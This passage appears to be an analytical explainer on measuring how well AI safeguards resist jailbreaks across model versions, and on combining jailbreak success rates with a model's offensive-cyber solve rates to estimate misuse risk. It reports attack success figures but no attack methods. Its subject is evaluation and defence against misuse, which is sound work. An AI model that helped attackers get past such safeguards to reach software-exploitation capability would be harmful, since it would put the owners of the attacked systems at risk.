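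A developer that reruns its old attacks would report a fall from 60% to 5%, which exaggerates the improvement because it had repaired those specific weaknesses. Comparing the original test of each version would show a fall only from 60% to 50%. That understates the improvement, because the attackers had become better in the meantime. The most useful comparison is the second row, where the new attacks succeed 90% of the time on the old safeguards and 50% on the new ones. Even this may understate the improvement, since the testers designed these attacks for the new version and could probably have done better than 90% against the old one if they had targeted it.

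OpenAI's refusal rates resemble the first row, because the attacker models targeted earlier GPT models. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 compare each version with the attacks of its own time. Nobody has published the second row for OpenAI's complete products. OpenAI would have to keep GPT-5.6's original safeguards available and let the same team attack both systems with the same access to produce it.

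Risk may have fallen by less than the jailbreak success rate, because a successful jailbreak of Astra gives an attacker a more capable model. The security company Irregular tested both models on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The share of jailbreak prompts that got past the model's refusals fell nearly fivefold, from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If an attacker's chance of success were the share of prompts that work multiplied by the share of challenges the model can solve, it would fall only about twofold, from about 6.2% to 3.2%.

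This calculation is crude. It leaves out the classifiers, which stop many of the attacks that get past the model. It also treats every challenge as equally harmful, though the ones only Astra can solve probably matter most.
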